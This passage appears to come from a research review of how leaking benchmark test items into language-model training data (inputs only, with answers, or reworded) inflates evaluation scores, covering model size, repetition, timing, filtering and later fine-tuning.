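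## Do inputs-only leaks, larger models and reworded items show the same pattern?

The GPT-2 experiments left out inputs-only leaks, used one small model and never reworded the test questions. Other controlled experiments have tested these cases. They mostly show that test inputs without answers help little more than similar text does, and that larger models gain more from leaked answers, but their results for reworded items conflict.

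### Answers against inputs alone

In an early comparison from January 2024, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. One version of the training data was clean, another also contained the test inputs, and a third contained the inputs followed by the test prompts and correct answers. They trained three models on each version.

| Test | Clean | Inputs only | Inputs, prompts and answers |
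| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (F1) | 9.07 ± 0.19 | 9.78 ± 0.12 | 11.45 ± 0.58 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (ROUGE-L) | 16.44 ± 0.93 | 17.91 ± 0.27 | 19.49 ± 0.04 |
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 48.34 ± 2.32 | 54.89 ± 0.80 | 51.02 ± 0.35 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 22.87 ± 0.09 | 23.03 ± 0.05 | 23.13 ± 0.09 |

Leaking only the inputs raised scores by 0.71 points on SQuAD, compared with 2.38 for the full leak, and by 1.47 points on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 3.05. On SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, the inputs-only leak produced a higher score than the full leak. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the prompts and labels added noise to these short texts. But none of the three models had really learned the task, since about 56% of the SST-2 items are positive and a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten them all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question,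 every model did worse than random guessing.

Even the clearer results on SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail are hard to interpret. The third version adds the test prompts as well as the answers, so some of its advantage may come from practice with the prompts. The experiments also include no control model trained on other news articles or Wikipedia passages, which might have helped as much as the test inputs did.

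*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) supplied that control for text classification. Dubey continued pretraining GPT-2 and Google's BERT either on the test texts without their labels or on the same number of other texts from the same dataset. Dubey then fine-tuned both versions of each model on 50 or 100 labeled examples. The experiment covered 25 tasks, with 20 to 100 random splits of each.

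Continued pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Using the test texts instead changed the average by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, and the average difference was less than one point on every task. Mistral 7B, a much larger model, showed the same pattern when it trained on the test prompts and answered without fine-tuning. Palavalli and colleagues expected an inputs-only leak to have the same effect as any other text of the same kind, and these results are good support for that, at least in classification.

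Dubey also found that contamination detectors can be misleading when only the inputs leak. A statistical test flagged Mistral after it had trained on the test texts of a news-classification task without their labels, although the leak had no measurable effect on its score.

For text generation, the best evidence comes from translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first dropped the roughly 10% of test items that they found in the training data. They then continued training from saved checkpoints of the clean models, with a leak added. The leak contained only the source sentences, only the translations, or both together in the format of the test prompt.

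Leaking source sentences paired with their translations raised BLEU by up to 30 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and up to about 9 in the smaller one. Leaking only the source sentences (an inputs-only leak) or only the translations had small effects that varied between languages. The translations-only leak is the closest counterpart to MASKED, which also did little to improve GPT-2's summaries.

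Paired translations are good training material, so the higher scores could reflect better translation. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore also tested the models on the following year's test set, which had not leaked. One-sided leaks changed the scores on both test sets by about the same amount. Paired leaks raised the average score on the leaked set by up to 26 BLEU points more than on the new one, so most of the largest gains were inflation. This comparison serves a similar purpose to an in-domain control but is less exact, because the two years' tests may differ in difficulty.

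A web crawler may also pick up the source sentences and the translations from separate files. To imitate this, the team added each side as a separate document, once, late in training. This inflated scores more than adding the translations alone but less than adding prompted pairs, and the inflation was larger when both documents fell into the same training batch. So a leak can inflate scores somewhat even if nothing in the data links each translation to its source sentence. These results come from one training order and one initialization per model size, and are more reliable as averages than for any single language pair.

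### Model size, copies and timing

The inflation from paired leaks was on average 2.5 times as large in the 8-billion-parameter translation model as in the smaller one. Model size has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) put questions from seven benchmarks into the training data, repeating them between 4 and 144 times, and held back 10,000 other questions from the same benchmarks. Comparing scores on the leaked and held-back questions removes the benefit of general practice, as the in-domain control does. After 7 billion tokens of training, four copies of the leaked questions gave a 124-million-parameter model a 5-point advantage on them and a 1.6-billion-parameter model a 20-point advantage.

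They trained a model with 774 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. It correctly answered 64.76% of the questions it had seen four times and 49.16% of the held-back ones. The small gain that Palavalli and colleagues measured on SQuAD therefore does not generalize to every model of this size.

The effect of size has exceptions. Jiang and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 Large with 60 copies of the CNN/Daily Mail test set, and its ROUGE-L rose by only 1.0 point, less than GPT-2 Small had gained from a single copy. They report no variation between runs for the larger model. A model also seems to need some knowledge of the material to benefit from a leak. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked translations from Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, languages they had excluded from the training data, and even 100 copies had no measurable effect on the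 larger model.

If larger models gain more from the same leak, contamination could change the order of models on a leaderboard as well as their scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that such reordering is rare among 47 public models, because contamination raises their scores fairly evenly. The researchers calibrated their method on 74 versions of Llama-2-7B with known training data. Some were trained on original test items, some on paraphrased test items and some, as a control, on only the legitimate training split.

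More copies of the leaked test data usually mean more inflation. But Jiang and colleagues found that scores on SQuAD, SST-2 and MMLU rose at first and then fell after about 10 copies, sometimes below those of the clean model. Kocyigit and colleagues saw a similar decline for a few language pairs, but average inflation from paired leaks kept growing up to 100 copies. Bordt and colleagues found no decline. The decline is probably specific to weak models with scores close to chance, and Jiang and colleagues say that it may not hold for all datasets.

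Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same texts into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that models trained on the larger corpus memorized them less well. This is a reason to expect a real leak to inflate scores less than the concentrated leaks in the GPT-2 study did.

The effect of timing is less obvious. Kocyigit and colleagues added leaks after 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or spread them evenly between 30% and 90%. In the larger model, 100 copies of the German–English test set caused an early spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Later leaks caused smaller spikes but had a larger effect at the end of training. Evenly spread copies had the largest final effect, and Bordt and colleagues also found that spaced repetition was the most effective kind.

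Going by these results, a leak just before fine-tuning, as in the GPT-2 study, would exaggerate the effect of a test set that appeared once, early in training. It could understate the effect of copies scattered throughout the training corpus.

### Reworded items

In the GPT-2 study, NOISED changed the answers but kept the original questions and documents. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied leaks in which the whole item is worded differently (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They call a training item a semantic duplicate if it looks different from a test item but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

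They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on exact or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. The model's gain on the other half comes only from practice on similar items, so the difference between the halves corresponds to the gain over an in-domain control. The table gives accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems.

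| Benchmark | Training items | Before | Leaked half | Other half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 66.0 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, training on exact or reworded items raised scores equally, by about 20 points on both the leaked and unleaked halves. Almost none of the gain was specific to the leaked items, much as on SQuAD in the GPT-2 study. Some of the gain probably came from the training answers, because Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote their reasoning.

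On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the leaked problems. Semantic duplicates helped with both the leaked half and the other half, but the 7.2-point rise on the other half is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may simply have become better at programming.

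Training on text about similar topics did not have these effects. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training documents most similar to the test items, leaving out true duplicates. Accuracy moved by less than 3 points on MuSR and MBPP. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Semantic duplicates did not raise accuracy on ZebraLogic either, and one kind lowered it by almost 9 points. But ZebraLogic is a poor test case, because Olmo 3's earlier training data already included about half of it word for word.

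The team also tested a smaller share of duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and mixed semantic duplicates of half the MuSR items into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate per item. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because clean fine-tuning lowered its score. The rate is realistic for one item, but 125 items had duplicates at once, so 5% of the training examples came from a single benchmark.

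The results of Schaeffer and colleagues appear to show the opposite. When they reworded the competition problems in their test set, MATH, or changed the numbers in them, their contaminated models solved at most 0.04%, no more than models without any leak.

Schaeffer and colleagues leaked the original items and reworded the test, while Spiesberger and colleagues reworded the leaked items and tested on the originals. The large difference in the models' abilities is probably more important. Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the MuSR problems, so it had skills to build on. The MATH models had at most 344 million parameters and solved almost nothing without a leak, so they had little to use except memorized text.

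*CleanScore* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. The researchers planted a leak of science questions from the ARC benchmark, which raised scores by 49 points. About half of that gain remained when they completely rewrote the test questions. They measured it against control questions in the same rewritten form, so general practice should not explain it.

Reworded items are also hard to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and then applied the filters that developers use. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. This supports Palavalli and colleagues' concern that searches miss noised leaks. Many of the duplicates are hardly leaks in the ordinary sense,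 though. One is a function for flattening a nested list, which programmers often write independently of MBPP.

Filters can also remove the wrong text. Jiang and colleagues deleted documents that shared word sequences with the test sets, and in some cases removed more than 30% of the training tokens without much change in the scores. They also sorted test items into "clean" and "dirty" by their overlap with the training data, as developers do to show that contamination did not matter. That comparison would not have revealed the leak in a model that had trained on every SQuAD test item with its answer, because F1 was 9.92 on the "clean" items and 10.21 on the "dirty" ones.

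### Does later training remove the advantage?

Models can forget leaked items. In one experiment by Bordt and colleagues, after training on about 100 tokens of new text per parameter, a small model lost all of its advantage on questions it had seen up to 144 times. Four copies raised OLMo-7B's scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared during the first 13% of its remaining training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found similar forgetting in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It ended training with an advantage of about 1 point on questions it had seen 4 times and 19 points on those it had seen 144 times.

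These researchers tested their models before any fine-tuning, which may be too early. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used the design closest to the GPT-2 study, with a leak in continued pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning. They continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, MBPP and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy jumped when the leaked items appeared in training, but by the end the contaminated models scored almost the same as clean ones.

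The advantage came back after the researchers trained the models further on the clean training splits, using either ordinary fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The gap then exceeded 2 points in all but one of the reported cases and reached 4 points in the smallest model. A developer who checks only the pretrained model could therefore miss a leak that raises the final score. Palavalli and colleagues measured their models after fine-tuning, which was the better choice, but they did not include a long stretch of clean pretraining between the leak and the fine-tuning.

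Each of these gaps is fairly uncertain on its own. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For accuracies between 30% and 70%, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval for each gap of about plus or minus 3.5 to 3.8 points, without counting variation between training runs. The consistent direction across models and tests is better evidence than any one gap.

Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus and HumanEval to see whether contamination had made them more capable. After ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated models had almost no advantage on these tests, so their lead on the leaked tests looks like inflation. After GRPO, they did better on these tests too, though by less than on the leaked ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more general learning. The HumanEval result is fair evidence for that, but GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems,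 so a model that remembers the originals may have an advantage.

The effect of fine-tuning can depend on how many copies of the test set leaked into pretraining. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the MATH training split, models pretrained with fewer than 10 copies became better at predicting the test solutions, while those with more than 10 became worse because fine-tuning made them forget solutions they had memorized.
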